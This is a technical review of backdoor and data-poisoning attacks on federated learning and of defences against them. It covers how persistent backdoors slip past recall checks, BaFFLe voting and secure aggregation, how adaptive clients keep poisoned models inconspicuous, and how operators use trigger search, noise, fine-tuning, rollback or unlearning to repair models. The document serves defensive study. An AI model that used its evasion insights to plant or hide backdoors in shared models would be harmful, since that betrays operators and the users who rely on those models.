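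Clean accuracy can be higher with a backdoor than without one. In the *CrowdGuard* experiment, the model selected by the Krum rule had an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 63.8%, 1.8 points higher than the unattacked model. *CrowdGuard* explains that Krum selects a single client's model, which may suit the test set better than an average of models from clients with very different data. This was a single round, but it shows that something unrelated to the backdoor can raise clean accuracy.

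### Recall for each class

Overall accuracy is an average, so an obvious refinement is to measure the recall of each class, which is the share of its test images that the model labels correctly. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, measured recall under label flipping, an attack in which malicious clients relabel all their images of a source class as a target class. The attack uses no trigger, and its aim is to make the model mistake ordinary images of one class for another, such as dogs for cats.

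In one experiment, 50 participants with evenly mixed data trained models for 200 rounds. With 10% of the participants malicious, recall of the source class on CIFAR-10 fell by 6.1 to 6.3 points, depending on the pair of classes. Recall of the target class rose by 1.6 to 3.0 points, and the other eight classes together changed by at most 0.34. Since the ten classes are equally common in the test set, overall accuracy should have fallen by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. Source-class recall is the better measure here because its fall of about 6 points is more than four times its standard error, which is about 1.3 points with 1,000 test images per class and a recall of 80%.

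When 40% of the participants were malicious, the model recognised no dogs, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. This 3.9-point drop is within the 5-point limit in *STAIN-FL*. Tolpegin and colleagues point out that such an attack is even harder to notice in a dataset with 100 or more classes, where one class can contribute at most one percentage point to overall accuracy.

Recall helps much less when the trigger is rare. In a test set with $C$ equal classes, a change within one class is $C$ times as large in that class's recall as in overall accuracy, measured in percentage points. The sampling error is also $\sqrt C$ times as large, so the net gain is a factor of $\sqrt C$, or about 3.2 for ten classes. If the five striped cars are among 1,000 test cars, the backdoor lowers recall for cars by 0.5 points, while the standard error at 90% recall is 0.95 points. If the trigger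 is an artificial patch, no test image contains it, so the backdoor can change recall only through side effects.

A natural trigger is easier to expose if the operator guesses what it is. For example, splitting the crime videos in *STAIN-FL* by lighting should reveal a backdoor that hides half of the crimes filmed in the dark, even with only a few dozen such videos. An operator who split them by location or time of year might miss it.

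The persistence results fit the idea that visible attacks tend to fade. When Tolpegin and colleagues let malicious participants take part only in the first 75 rounds, recall of the source class recovered quickly and ended at roughly the level of an unpoisoned model, though a few CIFAR-10 runs took 50 to 100 rounds longer to converge. When poisoning started at round 75 and continued to the end, final recall depended heavily on whether the last round included a malicious participant. In the attack on the dog class, it averaged 57.5% with one and 73.1% without.

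Honest clients had plenty of correctly labelled images of the attacked class, so the damage was easy to see and honest training repaired it. Recall was therefore most informative about an attack that didn't last. Attacks on a single class don't always fade quickly, though. In the *Neurotoxin* experiments, a backdoor that relabelled images of one CIFAR-10 class lasted 116 rounds. Tolpegin and colleagues also poisoned some models early, while they were still changing fast, which would have helped the models recover.

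### Comparing each model with the one before

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, proposed to look for sudden changes in the errors for each class. Their method, Backdoor detection via Feedback-based Federated Learning, asks clients to check each new shared model on their own data. For a class $y$, a client compares the last accepted model $f$ with the new model $f'$:

$$v(f,f',y) = \text{err}_y(f)-\text{err}_y(f').$$

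Here $\text{err}_y$ is the share of the client's images that belong to class $y$ and that the model misclassifies. The client makes the same comparison for images that the model wrongly assigns to $y$. With ten classes this gives 20 numbers, and the client checks whether they are unusual compared with the changes between recently accepted models. If enough clients vote against the new model, the server discards it and returns to the previous one. Because the clients examine only the shared model, the method works with secure aggregation.

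The main tests started from a model with over 90% accuracy. One malicious client used model replacement in three separate rounds, and the researchers ran each test five times. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model label cars in front of striped walls as birds, and none of the clients checking the model had such images. When clients compared each model with the last 20 changes, they detected every attack and rejected at most 4.3% of honest updates.

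BaFFLe thus caught a backdoor whose trigger its clients had never seen. This worked because replacing the whole model at once changed the errors on ordinary images in ways that differed from the normal changes between rounds. The attacker can test a poisoned model before submitting it, but only on its own data. When Andreina and colleagues had the attacker take this precaution, clients and server voting together still caught every attempt, while the server alone missed a third of them in two of three settings.

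BaFFLe's results depended on how many past changes the clients considered. On FEMNIST, it detected every attack with 20 past changes but none with 10, even though the attack relabelled a whole class of characters, which should be easy to see in the errors for each class. The rejection threshold is an average over the most recent quarter of these changes, so with 10 it averages only two values, which may be too few.

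Two later papers found BaFFLe much less reliable, though each proposed a rival defence. *CrowdGuard* tested it on CIFAR-10 against malicious clients that add a term to their loss to make their models look normal, and the attack success rate still reached 80%. The paper attributes this to BaFFLe's reliance on the model's final predictions, which an attacker will always try to keep inconspicuous. However, the shared model was less mature than in the original tests, and a model that is still changing quickly is harder for clients to compare against.

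*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) tested BaFFLe with a square patch on three image datasets and an inserted word on two text datasets. With 40% of the clients malicious, the ASR averaged more than 45% despite the defence. Detection worked better on text, where the backdoor disturbed ordinary predictions more than it did on images. This supports the view that BaFFLe detects a backdoor's side effects on ordinary predictions. But the experiment used 10 past changes, the number that had failed on FEMNIST, and trained on images for only 20 rounds, so the result may understate how well BaFFLe works when well tuned.

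A gradual attack should be harder for BaFFLe to catch than model replacement. Unscaled updates move the model in smaller steps, which should change its errors less, and clients judge each new model partly by comparing it with the poisoned models they have already accepted.

The comparison loses most of its usefulness once the attacker has left, because the last accepted model and the new one both contain the backdoor. If $\delta$ has hardly changed between them, its effect on the errors cancels out, so clients see only the normal changes of honest training and have no reason to vote against the new model. A repaired model might even draw more votes against it than a backdoored one, if the repair changed the errors abruptly.

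Andreina and colleagues included two attacks, in rounds 100 and 300, before they switched BaFFLe on. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate dropped sharply within a round each time because the model was still immature. Their results therefore don't show how BaFFLe performs when it starts with a model that already contains a lasting backdoor.

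## Can the effect be found or removed after the attacker has gone?

An operator can often repair a backdoored model after the attacker has left. The remedies with the best measured results require knowing which client was malicious, and some also require that client's cooperation or a full record of past updates. Without knowing the attacker's identity, an operator can still search the model for a trigger, disturb its weights or retrain it on trusted data, but there is less evidence that these methods remove a firmly planted backdoor.

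### Honest updates reveal very little

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides defences into two types. Outlier detection and robust aggregation act on client updates as they arrive, while removal methods change the shared model afterwards. Once the attacker stops, every update comes from an honest client, so the first type has no malicious update to reject or limit.

Honest clients do start from the backdoored weights, but their updates hardly show it. Suppose an honest client takes $J$ small steps with learning rate $\eta$. Compared with the update it would have sent if nobody had attacked the model, its update shifts by about

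$$-J\eta H\delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the weights and $H$ is the Hessian of the honest loss. This shift is the part of the attacker's change that the client's training removes in that round. If the backdoor persists because honest training hardly touches it, the shift is close to zero. With a learning rate of 0.01 and ten local steps, a change of 0.2 in a direction with curvature 0.01 shifts the update by only 0.0002. The server also has no unattacked model for comparison, and clients with similar data all shift in the same way, so none of them stands out.

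A server can examine old updates later only if it has kept them. Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Federated Unlearning* that practical systems hold client updates only briefly, because stored updates can leak information about the training data.

### Secure aggregation can block detection during the attack

With secure aggregation, the server can't inspect individual updates even while the attacker is active. In one common design, pairs of clients agree on secret random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose two clients have updates of 0.30 and −0.10 for one weight and agree on the number 5. The first sends 5.30 and the second sends −5.10. The server gets the correct total of 0.20 but can't work out either client's real update from its message.

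Secure aggregation also protects a malicious client. In the earlier scaled-up attack, one client sent +2.00 and the other nine updates cancelled out. Ten honest clients that each sent +0.20 would produce the same total. *CrowdGuard* describes this kind of masking as incompatible with leading backdoor defences. *Meta Federated Learning* (2021) states that inspecting updates is a privacy problem even without secure aggregation, because researchers have partially reconstructed training data from them.

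Some designs try to allow both privacy and detection. *SAFELearning* (2021) assigns clients to random subgroups and discloses part of the parameters so that the server can look for outliers. It reports much better resistance to backdoors, including repeated attacks. *CrowdGuard* examines the updates inside protected hardware. Andreina and colleagues avoid the problem by having clients judge only the shared model. All these defences must run while the attacker is still taking part.

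Secure aggregation also limits later repairs. If the server never had access to a client's individual updates, it can't subtract them or repeat the training without them.

### Searching the finished model for a trigger

An operator can still inspect the model itself. One approach, trigger inversion, looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model give the same label to many different clean images. For a suspected target label $\tau$, the search can take the form

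$$\min_p\ \sum_x \ell\big(f(x\oplus p),\tau\big)+\beta\lVert p\rVert ,$$

where $x\oplus p$ is image $x$ with pattern $p$ added, $\ell$ is the loss and $\beta$ sets the penalty for a large pattern. If a few pixels are enough to turn almost any digit into a "7", while other labels require changes across the image, label 7 is suspicious.

*FLIP* (2022) has honest clients run this search on their own images. They add the patterns they find to clean images, keep the correct labels and train the model on the result. The clients don't need to know the original trigger, the attacker's identity or the date of the attack. *FLIP* reports that this training substantially reduces the model's confidence in the attacker's label on triggered inputs.

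The training works by making honest clients' updates correct the backdoor. In the earlier model of a single corner pixel, honest training never changed the planted weight if the corner was always dark. If clients make that pixel bright in half their images, the curvature rises from 0 to 0.5. With the same learning rate and number of local steps as before, the attacker's change then halves in about 14 rounds. If the search finds a pattern that leaves the corner dark, the curvature stays at 0 and the training doesn't help.

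Testing every combination of original and target label takes 90 searches for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred. *FLIP* needs at most one search per target class because it looks for universal patterns that move images from all other classes to that target.

A suspicious pattern doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model, because an optimised pattern can also work on a model that nobody has poisoned, as in the *BackFed* experiments. The search can miss natural triggers that don't correspond to one small pattern, such as a racing stripe, which varies from car to car, or poor lighting, which changes every pixel.

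Testing the model on unusual inputs that it hasn't trained on can reveal some of these natural triggers. An operator might collect cars in odd colours, cars in front of unusual backgrounds and videos filmed in the dark. If a backdoor affects 30% of one such group, the chance that none of 20 images from the group triggers it is less than 0.1%. Wrong answers alone are weak evidence, because models often misclassify unusual inputs. They are more suspicious if most of them give the same label, particularly if an older version of the model didn't make that mistake. The operator doesn't need to know who attacked or when, but has to think of the right kind of input, and is very unlikely to guess an artificial patch.

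### Adding noise where honest training changes little

Sun and colleagues based their defence, FL-WBC, on the finding that attacks persist in directions where the honest loss is flat. Computing the full Hessian would be too expensive, so each honest client estimates where the curvature is low from how much its gradient changes between training steps. If $g_i$ is the gradient for one weight at step $i$, the client draws a random number $\upsilon$ and adds $\eta\upsilon$ to the weight when

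$$|g_i-g_{i-1}|\le|\upsilon| .$$

A small change in the gradient suggests low curvature, although it can also mean that the weight barely moved. The client only has to store its two previous sets of weights. It needs no information about who attacked, when the attack began or what the attacker wanted.

In the tests, each round had a 10% chance of being an attack round. In those rounds, five of the ten participants were malicious and taught the model wrong labels for one or ten images. The table shows how long the effect lasted after an attack and, where Sun and colleagues report it, the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. The comparison methods were the median, the trimmed mean, and differential privacy, which adds noise to all the weights.

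| Mislabelled images and data | FL-WBC | Noise on all weights | Median or trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, IID | 1 round, under 5 points | over 5 rounds, under 5 points | over 10 rounds |
| One, non-IID | within 5 rounds, under 5 points | over 10 rounds, under 5 points | over 10 rounds |
| Ten, IID | 1 round, under 3 points | 1 round, over 9 points | 5 to 8 rounds |
| Ten, non-IID | 1 round, under 10 points | 1 round, over 40 points | 7 to over 10 rounds |

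FL-WBC removed the effect faster than the robust combining rules and reduced accuracy less than adding noise to all the weights. With one mislabelled image and non-IID data, it could remove the effect within 2 rounds, but accuracy could then fall by nearly 15 points. Combining it with the median removed the effect of one image within 1 round on IID data and within 5 rounds on non-IID data, and accuracy fell by under 7 points.

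These results may not carry over to backdoors, because the tests used mislabelled images without a trigger. Adding noise to all the weights had a much smaller effect on the text backdoors in *Neurotoxin*. FL-WBC's honest clients also seem to have used the defence throughout training, including the attack rounds, so it may have weakened the attack from the start. The figures therefore don't show how well it would work if an operator switched it on after a long attack.

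Sun and colleagues also argue that an attacker can't adapt to the defence, because the noise is random and depends on honest clients' private data. But an attacker may not need to predict the noise, since a backdoor that tolerates small changes to the weights in any direction could survive it.

### Waiting, or fine-tuning on trusted data

The easiest response is to exclude the malicious client and let the others keep training. In the survey *Federated Unlearning*, Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model forgets a departed client by itself. They simulated 500 clients for 100 rounds, with 4% taking part in each round, and removed one client after round 50. When data was evenly mixed across clients (IID), the model still did better on the removed client's images in the last 50 rounds than a model that had never trained on them. With non-IID data, the difference disappeared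 within a few rounds.

Sun and colleagues found the opposite, with attacks lasting longer on non-IID data. But the survey measured how well the model retained what it had learned from an honest client's ordinary images, while Sun and colleagues measured whether it still gave the attacker's wrong labels. Honest training may affect the two differently.

Fine-tuning on a small trusted dataset is a more active approach. Fenaux and colleagues assume the server has clean examples amounting to 1–4% of the training data, perhaps from a trusted client, public sources or users who agreed to share them. They adapted a fine-tuning method that starts with a high learning rate and then varies it. The original method often destroyed the federated model's weights, so they limited the size of the gradients.

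With 2,000 clean images, their version removed an ordinary patch backdoor that one malicious client among 20 had planted in an 18-layer CIFAR-10 model. The server doesn't need to know which client was responsible or when it attacked. But Fenaux and colleagues expect fine-tuning to work mainly on weakly planted backdoors. A larger change to the weights takes more training to undo, which increases the risk of damaging clean accuracy.

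Fine-tuning on trusted data doesn't directly correct weights that receive no gradient from that data, even at a high learning rate. A very high rate might still break the backdoor by moving the surrounding weights, but it could also harm the model's ordinary behaviour.

In *Hammer and Anvil*, the best defences combined fine-tuning with outlier detection or robust aggregation, and none of the tested attacks defeated them, even though the attacker knew the server's defences and the honest clients' updates. The combination works because outlier detection or robust aggregation limits how far malicious updates can deviate, leaving a weaker backdoor for fine-tuning to remove. An operator who adds fine-tuning only after an undefended attack doesn't have this advantage.

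### Returning to an earlier model or starting again

If an operator knows when the attack began and has a copy of the shared model from before then, it can restore that copy. This removes the backdoor whatever its trigger, but also discards everything the model has learned since. At the Gboard example's pace of about a hundred rounds a day, described in the first section, going back three weeks would discard roughly 2,100 rounds.

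Keeping copies of the shared model takes fairly little storage. The network that Halimi and colleagues used has about 1.66 million weights, so at four bytes per weight a thousand copies would take less than 7 gigabytes. The copies are also compatible with secure aggregation, because they don't contain individual updates.

Choosing which stored model to return to is harder when nobody knows when the attack began. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) proposes Crab, a method that requires knowing which clients were malicious but not when they started. It estimates how strongly those clients influenced each stored model and returns to the latest one whose estimated sensitivity to them is below a set limit. Honest clients then continue from there, using selected stored information. The paper reports accurate recovery on three datasets.

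If someone has discovered the trigger, perhaps through a misclassification in use or a pattern search, the operator can use it to test old copies of the model for the backdoor, without knowing who planted it. If the backdoor only grew stronger over time, a binary search would find the first affected copy among a thousand in about ten tests. An operator who doesn't know the trigger, the attacker's identity or the start date can only choose an old copy and hope it is clean. If the attacker took part from the first round, there may be no clean copy.

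Researchers judge other methods against retraining from scratch without the malicious client. But Romandini and colleagues note in their survey that some of the original clients may no longer be available, and that retraining may take too much time, computation and energy. Retraining also requires knowing which clients to leave out. If the attacker is unknown, an operator could retrain with trusted clients only, but the model would lose whatever it had learned from the others.

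### Repeating the training from stored updates

Several methods try to reproduce the result of retraining with less computation. In *FedRecover* (2022), the server stores the shared model and every client's update from every round. Once it has identified the malicious clients, it repeats the training without them, estimating most of the honest updates instead of asking clients to recompute them.

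Honest clients computed the old updates from poisoned weights, so *FedRecover* corrects each one with an estimate of the curvature. If $w_t$ is the stored model in round $t$, $\hat w_t$ the repaired one, and $g_k(w_t)$ the stored update of client $k$, written as a gradient, the corrected update is

$$g_k(\hat w_t) \approx g_k(w_t)+H_k(\hat w_t-w_t).$$

The server estimates $H_k$ from earlier changes in the weights and updates. According to a survey by Romandini and colleagues, clients still compute exact updates in the first rounds, at regular intervals, when an estimate is suspiciously large, and at the end. *FedRecover* reports accurate recovery from attacks, including backdoors, on four datasets.

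With 6,500 devices per round, as in the older Gboard system, a record of 5,000 rounds would have to hold 32.5 million individual updates. Storing them would also create the privacy risk that secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

The survey describes other uses of stored updates. In FedEraser, the remaining clients do extra training to recalibrate the old updates. FAST subtracts the malicious clients' updates from the final model and repairs some of the damage with a small dataset on the server. Another method also subtracts the updates, then trains the result to imitate the old model on unlabelled data. The old model still contains the backdoor, but if the unlabelled data doesn't contain the trigger, it should mostly pass on its ordinary behaviour.

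All these methods need a list of clients to remove. Zhao and colleagues, whose 2026 method tries to avoid full retraining, also define the task as removing the contribution of a set of malicious clients. If nobody has identified the malicious clients, the stored updates are useful mainly for trying again to detect them.

### Asking the departing client to undo its training

Halimi and colleagues avoid stored histories by having the departing client do most of the work. The client first estimates the average of the other clients' models. If $w$ is the final shared model, $w_i$ the departing client's last local model and $N$ the number of clients, with equal weighting this is

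$$w_{\text{ref}}=\frac{Nw-w_i}{N-1} .$$

It then reverses its normal training. Instead of reducing the loss $F_i$ on its own data, it increases the loss while keeping the model within a distance $r$ of that average:

$$\max_v F_i(v) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert v-w_{\text{ref}}\rVert\le r .$$

The limit matters because the loss can grow without bound, which could leave the client with a model no better than a random one. Finally, the remaining clients train the model for a few more rounds to restore its accuracy.

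The average of the other clients' models still contains the backdoor. The method weakens the backdoor by making the model do worse on the departing client's data, which include the triggered images.

In one test, one of five clients had added a trigger to 66% of its images. After unlearning and one round of further training on MNIST, the model had a clean accuracy of 95.3% and an attack success rate of 11.38%. Retraining from scratch took more than five rounds to reach similar figures. To reach 98.13% clean accuracy, the unlearning method needed 167 MB of communication and retraining needed 453 MB. Across all the datasets, the method reduced communication by a factor of up to 24.

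Halimi and colleagues also found that the attack success rate was similar to that of a fully retrained model, which suggests that little of the backdoor remained. But the experiment assumes that the malicious client honestly reverses its own attack. A real attacker could refuse, use only its clean images for unlearning or return another poisoned model. The method is more realistic for an honest organisation, such as a hospital, that discovers a problem in its own data. It also requires someone to know which client should run it.

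*BadFU* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a client can use an unlearning request to activate a backdoor. The client first trains on both backdoored examples and others that suppress the backdoor, then asks the server to forget the suppressing examples.

### Resetting the weights most sensitive to the poisoned data

Balordi, Stella and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem*, also avoid storing past updates. They reset the weights that seem to contain the most information about the data the model should forget. The score for weight $i$ is

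$$\left(\frac{h_i^{\text{forget}}}{h_i^{\text{all}}}\right)^2 ,$$

where the two values of $h_i$ are the curvature of the loss on the data to forget and on all the data.

Suppose a tenth of the training images are poisoned. A weight that matters only for those images might have a curvature of 0.5 on them and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.05, and its score would be 100. A weight with the same curvature on poisoned and clean images scores 1. The method therefore targets weights that affect triggered inputs but that honest training hardly corrects, which are good places for a lasting backdoor.

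Balordi and colleagues tested whether resetting selected weights would remove a backdoor from an MNIST model with five clients, one of which had added a white-square trigger to its images. Over 20 runs, the reset reduced the average attack success rate from 99.99% to 10.14%. They treat about 10% as the target because random guessing among ten digits would give that rate. A better baseline is a model retrained without the malicious client, which had an attack success rate of 0.11%.

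The reset model identified the correct digit in only 57.4% of triggered images, compared with 99.1% for the retrained model, so the repair was incomplete by this measure too. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 10 points for the attack success rate and 21 points for accuracy on triggered images.

The operator can't calculate the score without knowing who the attacker was, because the server has to know which data to remove. Every client also has to calculate curvatures, and a malicious client could send false values that cause the wrong weights to be reset.

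Choosing the right weights to reset may matter less if the remaining clients then retrain them. In a separate CIFAR-10 test without a backdoor, one more training pass greatly reduced the advantage of the scored weights over randomly chosen ones. This makes the periodic resets that Vuillod and colleagues tested more attractive when the attacker is unknown, since they don't require finding the backdoor.

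### Checking whether the repair worked

In experiments, researchers can measure how well a repair works because they know the trigger. An operator who doesn't know the trigger needs another test, and accuracy on clean data can't serve as one.

In a federation of five hospitals, the operator could try removing each hospital's contribution in turn, but would still have to decide which of the five repaired models was clean. Trying every client is impractical in a federation with millions of phones, and several phones might have attacked together.

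The operator could run a pattern search before and after the repair. If the first search finds a small, effective pattern that no longer works on the repaired model, that is evidence of improvement. The second search is still needed because the repair may have blocked that pattern without removing the original trigger. Finding nothing in the second search is weaker evidence, since the search could have missed the backdoor.
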